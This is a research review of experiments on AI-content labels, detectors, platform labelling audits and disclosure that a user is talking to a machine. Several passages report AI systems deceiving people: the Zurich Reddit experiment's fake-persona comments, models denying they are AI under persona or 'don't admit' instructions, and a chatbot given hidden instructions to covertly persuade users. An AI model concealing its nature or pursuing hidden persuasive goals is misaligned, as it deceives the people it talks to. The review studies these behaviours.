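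Detectors that judge text by its style can be wrong because a person can write like a machine and a machine can imitate a person. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore includes text imitating a specific author in its tests of three detectors. Accuracy has also varied widely between products and over time. OpenAI withdrew its style-based classifier in 2023, as Information Age recounts, while the best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on standard tests. A watermark test has a firmer basis, because its designers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given score. By contrast, a style detector's error rate is estimated from a sample of texts, and may be much higher for writers unlike those in the sample.

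Even a known and low error rate can mislead people. A false alarm rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of human texts. It does not mean that 1% of the flagged texts are human. That share depends on how common machine writing was to begin with. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 essays, catches 80% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| Machine-written essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged essays that are human |
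|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 50 | about 1% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 90 | about 10% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 99 | about 55% |

In the last row, most of the accused students are innocent, although the detector is as accurate as in the first row. If light editing cuts detection to 17%, the detector in the middle row catches only 170 machine-written essays but still flags 90 human ones. Missing more machine-written essays thus raises the share of accusations that are wrong, here to about a third.

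If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays written without AI, a student who writes 40 such essays has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. That makes the detector too unreliable to decide a case alone. A university could use a much stricter threshold, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues do, and accept that it will miss more AI-written essays. It could also treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student.

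### What platforms show viewers

Marks in images and video should reach viewers more easily, because platforms can read them automatically and viewers don't have to suspect anything first. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried content credentials. Its reporters then posted the clip on eight large platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, which viewers had to click into the description to find. The notice labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

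In a larger audit that autumn, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used for the upload. The generators were partly at fault, since Meta did not appear to be adding credentials to images from its own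 AI site.

The auditors used well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output, posted to platforms that had promised to label it, and made no reported effort to hide anything. Because these conditions were favourable, the share of all synthetic content that gets a label is probably lower. However, both Indicator audits came before the European and Californian marking duties began in August 2026, so they don't show what happens under those duties.

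Missing technology only partly explains why viewers aren't told that content is AI-generated. Some platforms have this information but don't always show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. The Star (2025) reported that platforms able to detect AI videos don't always flag them right away. California's display requirement, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses this gap directly, as China's platform rules already do.

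### Marking authentic content instead

Because people who make deceptive fakes have reason to avoid marking them, some in the industry would rather certify what is real. A camera signs each photograph when it is taken, editing software records the changes, and a news site shows readers the whole history. The C2PA standard also supports this use, and Sony and Nikon are members of the coalition behind it. The incentives are much better than for marking fakes, because honest photographers want proof that forgers can't easily produce.

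Camera credentials are useful today to a news agency defending a disputed picture, but they work as a general way to tell real from fake only once nearly everyone takes part. Suppose a platform carries equal numbers of real and fake flood pictures, and only real ones have camera credentials. If 5% of the real pictures are signed, about 49% of the unsigned pictures are still real, so viewers learn almost nothing from a missing signature. If 95% are signed, only about 5% of the unsigned pictures are real. Viewers can then sensibly distrust unsigned pictures, but they will wrongly distrust photographers whose real pictures are unsigned.

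Those people are likely to include witnesses with old phones and anyone who strips metadata for safety, such as someone filming police in a country where that is dangerous. They also include everyone who took a photograph before the system existed. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, told The Washington Post of a "potential dystopia" where people must mistrust all video and photography until someone authenticates it. Indicator already lists the dismissal of real images as synthetic among the problems with labels.

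Certification also gives power to whoever decides which cameras, programs and companies count as trusted signers. If a small developer can't afford the process, its users' pictures could be treated as suspect. The scheme also depends on platforms even more than AI labels do. Viewers lose a warning when a platform strips the credentials from a synthetic clip, as all eight platforms did with the Sora clip, but stripping them from genuine photographs makes every honest photographer on the site look suspect.

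## Experiments with labels on AI-generated content

Platforms labelled only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified in the September 2026 audit *Drowning in AI Slop*. Experiments avoid this problem by showing a label to everyone in one group and to nobody in another. They test whether people who are shown a label notice it, understand it and act on it.

A label could change whether people recognise that AI made something, how accurate they think it is, whether it persuades them, whether they share it, and how much they trust its publisher. The effects differ a lot between these outcomes. People readily believe a label about origin, and they usually find the labelled content slightly less credible. But a label hardly changes how far a written argument persuades them, and a deepfake can keep much of its influence over people who know it is fake.

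The policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023) found little direct evidence on such labels and drew instead on research about fact-checkers' warnings. There is much more evidence now, but several studies published in 2025 collected their data in 2023 or 2024, when fewer people were familiar with generative AI.

### Recognising that AI made it

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all four arguments. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the argument, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. Among the people told it was AI, 94.6% believed it. Among those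 told nothing, 31% thought AI had written the text, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

That is a large gain from one line of text, but 89% of the people in the second group also believed their label, which was false. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, likewise found that an AI label made people see less human involvement in a picture whether or not AI had made it. People seem to take labels about origin on trust, so a wrong label changes their beliefs about as much as a correct one.

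*Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs for social media images. All ten led participants to think that AI had generated or edited the content, but participants trusted some designs more than others, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025).

Experiments probably overstate how many people would notice a label in daily life, because participants often see a single post with nothing else on the screen. Even so, some participants in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) said they had at first missed the label, a small banner under the picture.

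### Judging accuracy

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides the best evidence on perceived accuracy because it used a random sample of the British public rather than online volunteers. In mid-2024, 3,861 people read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a one-sentence notice that ChatGPT had generated the report.

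People who saw the label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. Their interest in the policy fell by a similarly small amount. The label didn't change their support for basic income or their general concern about online misinformation.

Unfamiliarity with AI may explain part of the drop in accuracy ratings. Before seeing the article, a random half of the participants read a short, neutral explanation of what generative AI is and how news media use it. The label lowered ratings by roughly 0.08 points in that group, compared with 0.24 among the other participants. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the drop larger. They suggest that it may have made AI seem more normal, in which case the drop should shrink as people get used to AI-written news.

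Results for images are less consistent. In October 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 3,223 Americans one social media post containing a misleading AI image that had circulated online. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) asked 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 whether the event in each picture had really happened, and found an effect about twice as large. *It Works When It Works* found no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. The German result doesn't suggest that the effect is fading, but the studies differed in their pictures, questions and countries, so they can't establish a trend.

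### Being persuaded

In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI-written made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 2.0, so the label could have reduced the arguments' effect, but probably by no more than a fifth. Older participants, however, were about 3 points less persuaded when they thought the author was an AI rather than a human expert.

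Labels could have a larger effect than this experiment found, for two reasons. The label described the author as an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than the wording any law requires. The arguments also relied on evidence and endorsements rather than personal stories, which people may discount more than statistics when they come from a machine.

Still, other research mostly agrees. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's stated intentions. In research that *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews, however, an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part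 of the loss.

If an AI label doesn't change how persuasive an argument is, that isn't obviously a problem. The case for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A reader might reasonably check the facts more carefully if an AI wrote it, but has no reason to reject its logic for that reason.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

A filmed confession is evidence only if the person really said those words. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official seems to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video they were about to watch "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. A control group watched a version in which the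 noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The second experiment, with 275 participants, had all of these conditions:

| What people saw | Average guilt rating | Average rating of whether the video was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Control video, no confession audible | −0.29 | 0.00 |
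| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |

The specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect on guilt ratings by just over 60%. But participants who received it still thought the official more likely to be guilty than the control group did, even though most of those warned should have had no evidence of guilt left. Clark and Lewandowsky found the same among participants who said they believed the warning.

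The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, but it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from general caution rather than knowledge about the video. The general warning also lowered guilt ratings for a real video of the same confession, from 2.18 to 1.49.

The researchers acknowledge an important weakness in these experiments. Participants had to judge a fictional official from a fake video inside a made-up story, so some may have assumed that the confession was part of the plot.

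A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), also used a fictional case. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a suspected deepfake and its content probably false reduced the accusation's influence, but people who saw the warning still gave the politician higher guilt scores than people who never saw the video. The warning affected whether people thought the video was fake much more than whether they thought the politician was guilty.

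Real politicians may be vulnerable in the same way. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the targeted candidates, even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

### Sharing

An "AI-generated" label did little to reduce people's stated willingness to share a misleading image. Wittenberg and colleagues measured a drop of 0.04 standard deviations in their first experiment and 0.07 in their second, which had 4,356 participants, but neither drop was statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on sharing.

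*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* did find that labels made people less willing to share political news posts. Its two experiments had 11,044 participants in total, so they could detect smaller effects than the other studies could. Most likely, a plain AI label reduces sharing slightly.

All of these figures describe what people said they would do, and data on what they actually do on platforms are scarce. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two 2026 studies reporting that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise an older analysis of warning labels on Twitter, which found no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although warnings that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. Platforms could measure the effect of AI labels by randomly varying their wording or size and counting shares.

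### True content that carries a label

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading AI images, so any loss of belief in their study counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also included true claims and photographs taken by people. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether news posts were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on the AI images, and a third saw labels with some mistakes. The table shows how the two groups with labels compared with the group without:

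| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | More people wrongly rejected it | More people correctly rejected it |
| Human-made image | No clear change | More people wrongly believed it |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as probably false and unlabelled ones as probably true. The researchers had hoped that labels would make people think harder about every post. The benefit was also small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

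To measure whether labels helped overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated each person's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones regardless of any general tendency to believe or doubt:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims that a person rated true, $F$ is the share of false claims they rated true, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person who judged equal numbers of true and false claims, and didn't lean toward either answer, would get about 59% right with the first score and 58% with the second. The difference was only just statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that labels didn't make people better at spotting falsehoods.

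Other studies also found that labels made true content somewhat less credible. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that people believed true political posts less when a label marked the image as AI-generated. In a test of science posts on 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI authorship made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. In an earlier study of news headlines, Altay and Gilardi (2024) attributed readers' doubt to their assumption that AI had written the whole piece.

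Some of this doubt is justified, at least for images. A reader who believes a true report of a flooded high street partly because of its picture should believe it less after learning that the picture is AI-generated. The label does harm only if it makes the reader believe the report less than they would have with no picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues didn't show any group the claims without pictures, so their results can't separate reasonable doubt from overreaction. The doubt that Wang and colleagues found is harder to justify, because their label lowered accuracy ratings for an article whose facts readers could check just as easily with or without it.

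### Unlabelled content that gains credibility

If people get used to labels, they may assume that anything without one is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by showing participants six AI images and six real photographs, with labels on only three of the AI images. After seeing at least one label, people rated the authenticity of unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The label lowered ratings of the pictures that carried it by 0.09, about five times as much.

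Part of that increase is desirable, because some of the unlabelled pictures were real photographs. Their ratings rose by 0.024, while ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance. The study was too small to show whether the two increases differ. Partial labelling probably does make unlabelled content seem more authentic, but only slightly. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found this effect, whereas *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it.

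A small effect could still matter because so much content has no label. If every labelled AI image loses 0.09 in perceived authenticity and every unlabelled one gains 0.019, the total gain exceeds the total loss when fewer than about 17% of AI images are labelled. Instagram labelled slightly less than that in Indicator's 2026 audit. The calculation is rough and probably exaggerates the danger, since people are unlikely to read much into a missing label if they rarely see labels. But it suggests that a platform gains little from labelling a small fraction of its synthetic content.

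Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs, such as an old picture of a flood presented as today's. Those photographs correctly had no label because AI hadn't made them, so labeling more AI-generated images wouldn't solve this problem.

### The penalty for disclosing

Labels also affect how people see whoever used the AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, summarises the explanation as a loss of perceived legitimacy, or roughly, that others thought using AI was not a proper way to do the work. Trust fell even among participants who already suspected AI use. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so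 a legal duty to disclose doesn't protect honest people from this loss of trust.

This gives people a reason not to disclose that they used AI. If disclosing always loses them one unit of trust and being caught hiding it loses them three, hiding it loses less trust on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in three. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed*, who made images for a finance and economics magazine on Instagram, used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. The creator didn't disclose this for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past.

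Many book authors seem to make the same choice. Dibia cites an analysis of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction in which books with a lot of detected AI text reached the top sales ranks, and none of them disclosed it. AI detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain why none did.

Leaving a book unlabeled doesn't fully protect its author, because readers speculate about AI use. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. The most frequently accused book still averaged 4.1 stars, so suspicion may do an author fairly little harm, but authors who wrote every word themselves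 have no easy way to answer the accusation.

More detailed disclosure might soften the penalty by showing how little the AI did. *Unspectacular Feed* tested a system in which creators record which parts of an image they altered, with what tool, and why. The 15 creators who tried it said it helped them explain their decisions. But the 15 viewers who examined such posts didn't consistently trust the content more, even when they approved of the disclosure. The reason given for using AI can matter too. In a study cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, readers responded better when a news outlet said it had used a generated image to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money.

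Article 50's editorial exception for text gives publishers another way to avoid the penalty, and so a useful incentive to check facts.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about content's origin with labels warning that it may mislead. In their first experiment, a "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "false" label by 0.23, compared with 0.14 for "AI-generated". The difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The labels that didn't mention AI also reduced people's stated willingness to share the content, but the AI label did not.

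The second experiment varied separately whether a label said that AI had generated the image and whether it said that the image could mislead people. A label with both messages lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect in either experiment. However, this combined effect was no larger than expected from adding the messages' separate effects, and the effects on sharing were weaker than in the first experiment.

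Pawelczyk and colleagues found that their two labels had almost the same effect, lowering perceived authenticity by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. However, the text under their "misleading" label also mentioned AI. Participants may have reacted to the mention of AI, or they may have treated any label as a general sign to be careful.

Small changes in a label's wording can greatly change what people think it means. In a study by Epstein and colleagues (2023), people correctly took "AI generated" to describe how content was made, but they took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A "manipulated" label on a film with a digitally de-aged actor would therefore wrongly suggest that its makers meant to mislead viewers. More detailed labels may help. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people rated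 them as clearer, more informative and more trustworthy than less detailed ones, and engaged with the posts just as much.

Even a plain origin label misleads some people. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, participants said on average that the "AI-generated" label had at least somewhat helped them understand whether the content was true, though the label contained no information about that. In the first experiment, people rated it less helpful on this point than the other labels.

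Harm labels discourage belief in misinformation more than origin labels do, but someone must first establish that the content is misleading. A generator can label its own output as synthetic automatically, but it can't predict whether a user will post a flood video as a joke, an illustration or fake news. Using origin labels in place of fact-checks unfairly penalises the illustration and misses false claims made with real photographs. The two kinds of label work better as separate measures, with an origin label on synthetic content generally and a warning only where someone has checked the claim.

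### Labels that inform without changing belief

Defenders of labels can reply that many of these experiments measure the wrong thing, because people have a right to know what they are looking at. In a 2024 survey reported in The Dais' *Human or AI*, 82% of Canadian residents wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes so that they would know what they were looking at. Wittenberg and colleagues note that a label with little effect on sharing may be desirable if its purpose is only to explain how content was made.

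The high recognition rates support this reply, but the reply doesn't justify every label that leaves belief unchanged. How much a label should change belief depends on how much the content's value as evidence rests on its origin. Readers who learn that AI wrote an argument need not judge it differently, but if they learn that a confession is fake, they should disregard it completely.

A good test would ask participants whether they think the content is AI-generated, what they think the label means, and whether they believe the claim. It would include true and false claims, synthetic and real pictures, and a group that sees the claims without pictures. For a synthetic picture of a real flood, the label has informed viewers if they know that a model made the picture and no longer treat it as proof of how deep the water was, but still believe that the street flooded when the weather service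 reports it. Their belief in the claim should be close to that of people who saw the claim without the picture.

Researchers should also check whether people act on what they learn from a label, for example by looking for another source. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-generated" label didn't make people more likely to say they would look for further information. A label that described the image as edited or digitally altered made them less likely to say so, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough to dismiss the image.

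## Experiments with telling people they are talking to a machine

At its developers' conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of two calls made by Duplex, a system that phones businesses for its users. Duplex booked a haircut in one call and asked a restaurant about a table in the other. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and neither employee appeared to notice that the caller was a machine. After several days of criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. When Google released it, calls opened with a statement that an automated service was calling.

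A much more serious concealment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the total at more than a thousand comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

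The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impractical and that they had checked every comment for harm, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

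The Zurich researchers' defence is partly reasonable, since forum members had asked for counterarguments and the question matters. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The Zurich experiment also couldn't show what effect disclosure has, because none of the accounts disclosed that AI wrote their comments. In a preliminary write-up, the researchers reported that no user had voiced suspicion of this, which suggests the concealment worked well.

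The invented identities made the deception worse. Readers can judge a general argument about policing without knowing who wrote it, but "I am a Black man and I oppose this movement" is testimony, which is worthless if no such man exists. An interaction notice on those accounts would have told readers that they were talking to a machine and, therefore, that the testimony was false.

### How often people mistake AI for a human

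In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the human. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would pick the AI as the human half the time. The five-minute version had 284 participants and the 15-minute version 205. Every language model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human, and some also had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

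| System | Persona | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | – | 23% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than the humans it competed with when it was given the persona, but it usually lost without it. The deployer's instructions therefore matter at least as much as the choice of model, and anyone who wants to deceive people can write the paragraph of instructions needed.

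These judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, whereas a forum member or a restaurant employee has no particular reason to suspect it. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted who judged correctly, which weakens the case for replacing notices with public education. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few people would try either on a stranger.

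Voice systems were less convincing. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that none of the systems it evaluated passed a similar test with spoken conversation. They failed partly because of how they sounded, but they also struggled to understand speech and to keep up a conversation. Duplex's task was easier, because a call about a haircut follows a predictable pattern and the person at the other end is busy.

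### Sales calls and cooperation games in 2019

The best-known experiment on how disclosure affects sales is Luo, Tong and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). More than 6,200 customers of a financial company received highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was the same.

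The lost sales may not be a harm. Some of those customers presumably didn't want to discuss their finances with a machine, and the notice let them act on that. Others may have turned down a good offer out of prejudice. The sales figures don't show how many customers were in each group. But they do show that a company that discloses voluntarily may lose most of its sales to one that doesn't, which is a strong argument for requiring every company to disclose. Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but Article 50 doesn't allow that delay.

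In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. The researchers paired people with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot, and many rounds of cooperation by the bot didn't restore it.

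Here people's distrust did cost them money in the game. The result still doesn't justify lying to them, but it suggests that an accurate interaction notice can lead people to assume, wrongly, that the machine won't cooperate.

Both experiments came before ChatGPT, and in the sales calls, customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly. The penalty has probably shrunk since then, but it is unclear by how much without a repeat of the sales experiment.

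### Being persuaded and feeling heard

Gallegos and colleagues found that labels on written arguments barely changed how persuasive the arguments were. The same seems to be true of conversations. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking to a human.

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were more open to political messages from the opposing side when they thought AI had written them. They were also more willing to share the counterarguments and felt less animosity towards the other side. One plausible reason is that a machine doesn't seem to belong to either side. This openness might be good for a polarised country, but neutrality is a poor assumption about a machine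 that somebody has instructed to win the argument. A notice that says only "I am an AI" could then make people less wary of such a machine.

Results differ for emotional support. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people did, until the recipients learned where the replies came from. Rubin and colleagues (2025) similarly found, across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, that people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them.

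This loss seems reasonable. A kind message from a friend is comforting partly because the friend took the trouble to write it, which isn't true of the same words from a chatbot. Concealing the source would preserve the comfort by preserving a false belief. But the loss depends on people learning something from the notice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* found that when people had knowingly opened a chat with a chatbot, a banner stating that it was AI had no detectable effect on how understood they felt.

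### Companion users who already know

People who use companion chatbots have chosen to talk to software, so they rarely mistake it for a person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on its 183 participants' loneliness or relationships with other people. However, participants who wanted more social connection attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, even though they knew it was software, and those who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

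The null result is only partly reassuring, because a trial with about 90 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations but will often miss anything smaller. Averages can also hide opposite effects in different people. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a longer-term experiment in which some heavy or emotionally expressive users seemed to become lonelier and more reliant, while others got short-term relief.

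### The dispute over reminders

New York and several other states require companion services to remind users every few hours that they are talking to a machine. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may be ineffective or harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

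Several studies show that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at school. Confiding in anyone tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might strengthen the bond that lawmakers want to weaken. A reminder might also cause distress. Some users find comfort in a companion but also feel sad that it is artificial, and Laestadius expects that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone. The worst outcome the two researchers raise is suicide, and they cite a young person whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot in its reality.

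The first of these claims is in some tension with the rest. If users already know that the companion is a machine, a reminder gives them no new information, and it isn't clear why it should make them confide more or feel lonelier. The best answer is that people can know a fact without thinking about it, and a reminder brings it to mind. But Alex Bores's defence of New York's reminders rests on the same assumption. If it is right, an interruption could weaken the person's attachment, strengthen it or simply upset them, and we can't find out which by arguing.

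In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo rightly says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. The evidence that they cause harm is also thin. It consists mostly of findings about attachment and disclosure in general. One terrible message can't show how often reminders put people at risk, or whether a reminder contributed to that message.

This critique mostly doesn't apply to some uses of reminders. Laestadius limits her main point to people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". A young child may not understand what an AI companion is, and an adult may become confused during a very long conversation. A reminder that also suggests a break, like California's for minors, at least gives the user something to do.

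Timing is harder to regulate. A reminder on a three-hour timer is as likely to interrupt someone describing their grief as someone planning dinner. Laestadius wants researchers to find out when services should pause reminders. This seems sensible, but as with China's companion rules, services would have to monitor what users are feeling.

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning willing adult users of a companion app to a notice at the start, repeated reminders, or reminders with a suggested break, then measuring attachment, distress and time spent over several months. It would need far more than 183 people and a way to help anyone who got worse. Until then, the case is weak both for repeating the notice to adults who opened a companion app themselves and for banning such reminders.

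### An honest answer on request

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot should say it is an AI whenever someone directly asks. This lets users stay absorbed in a story and still check if they become unsure. The paper distinguishes the chatbot's identity from the role it plays, so a companion may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?"

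They then tested whether models do this, asking 20 versions of the question under 35 different sets of instructions. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the six text models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Telling a model that it was a 20-year-old woman called Jane cut the rate to under 50% in most of them. When instructed not to admit to being AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

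The models are now old and the test covered single questions in English, so current rates may be better. Still, the drop with Jane is worrying because nobody had asked the models to deceive. A company that gives its support bot a name and a personality could cause the same failure without meaning to. Gausen and colleagues suggest training disclosure into the model so that a deployer can't easily switch it off.

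Disclosure on request only helps people who ask, and training can't change that. Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment asked directly whether they were talking to a machine in only 19% of games, even though their only task was to find the human. A parent who hears a cloned voice of their child begging for ransom money is very unlikely to ask. On-request disclosure therefore works best as an addition to a notice at the start, though neither will stop a criminal who runs their own model.

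### Covert and open persuasion

People can know that they are talking to a machine without knowing what it has been instructed to do. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it, all of whom knew it was AI. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers gave one group's chatbot an extra instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", to argue against the user's view of universal basic income. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

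Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

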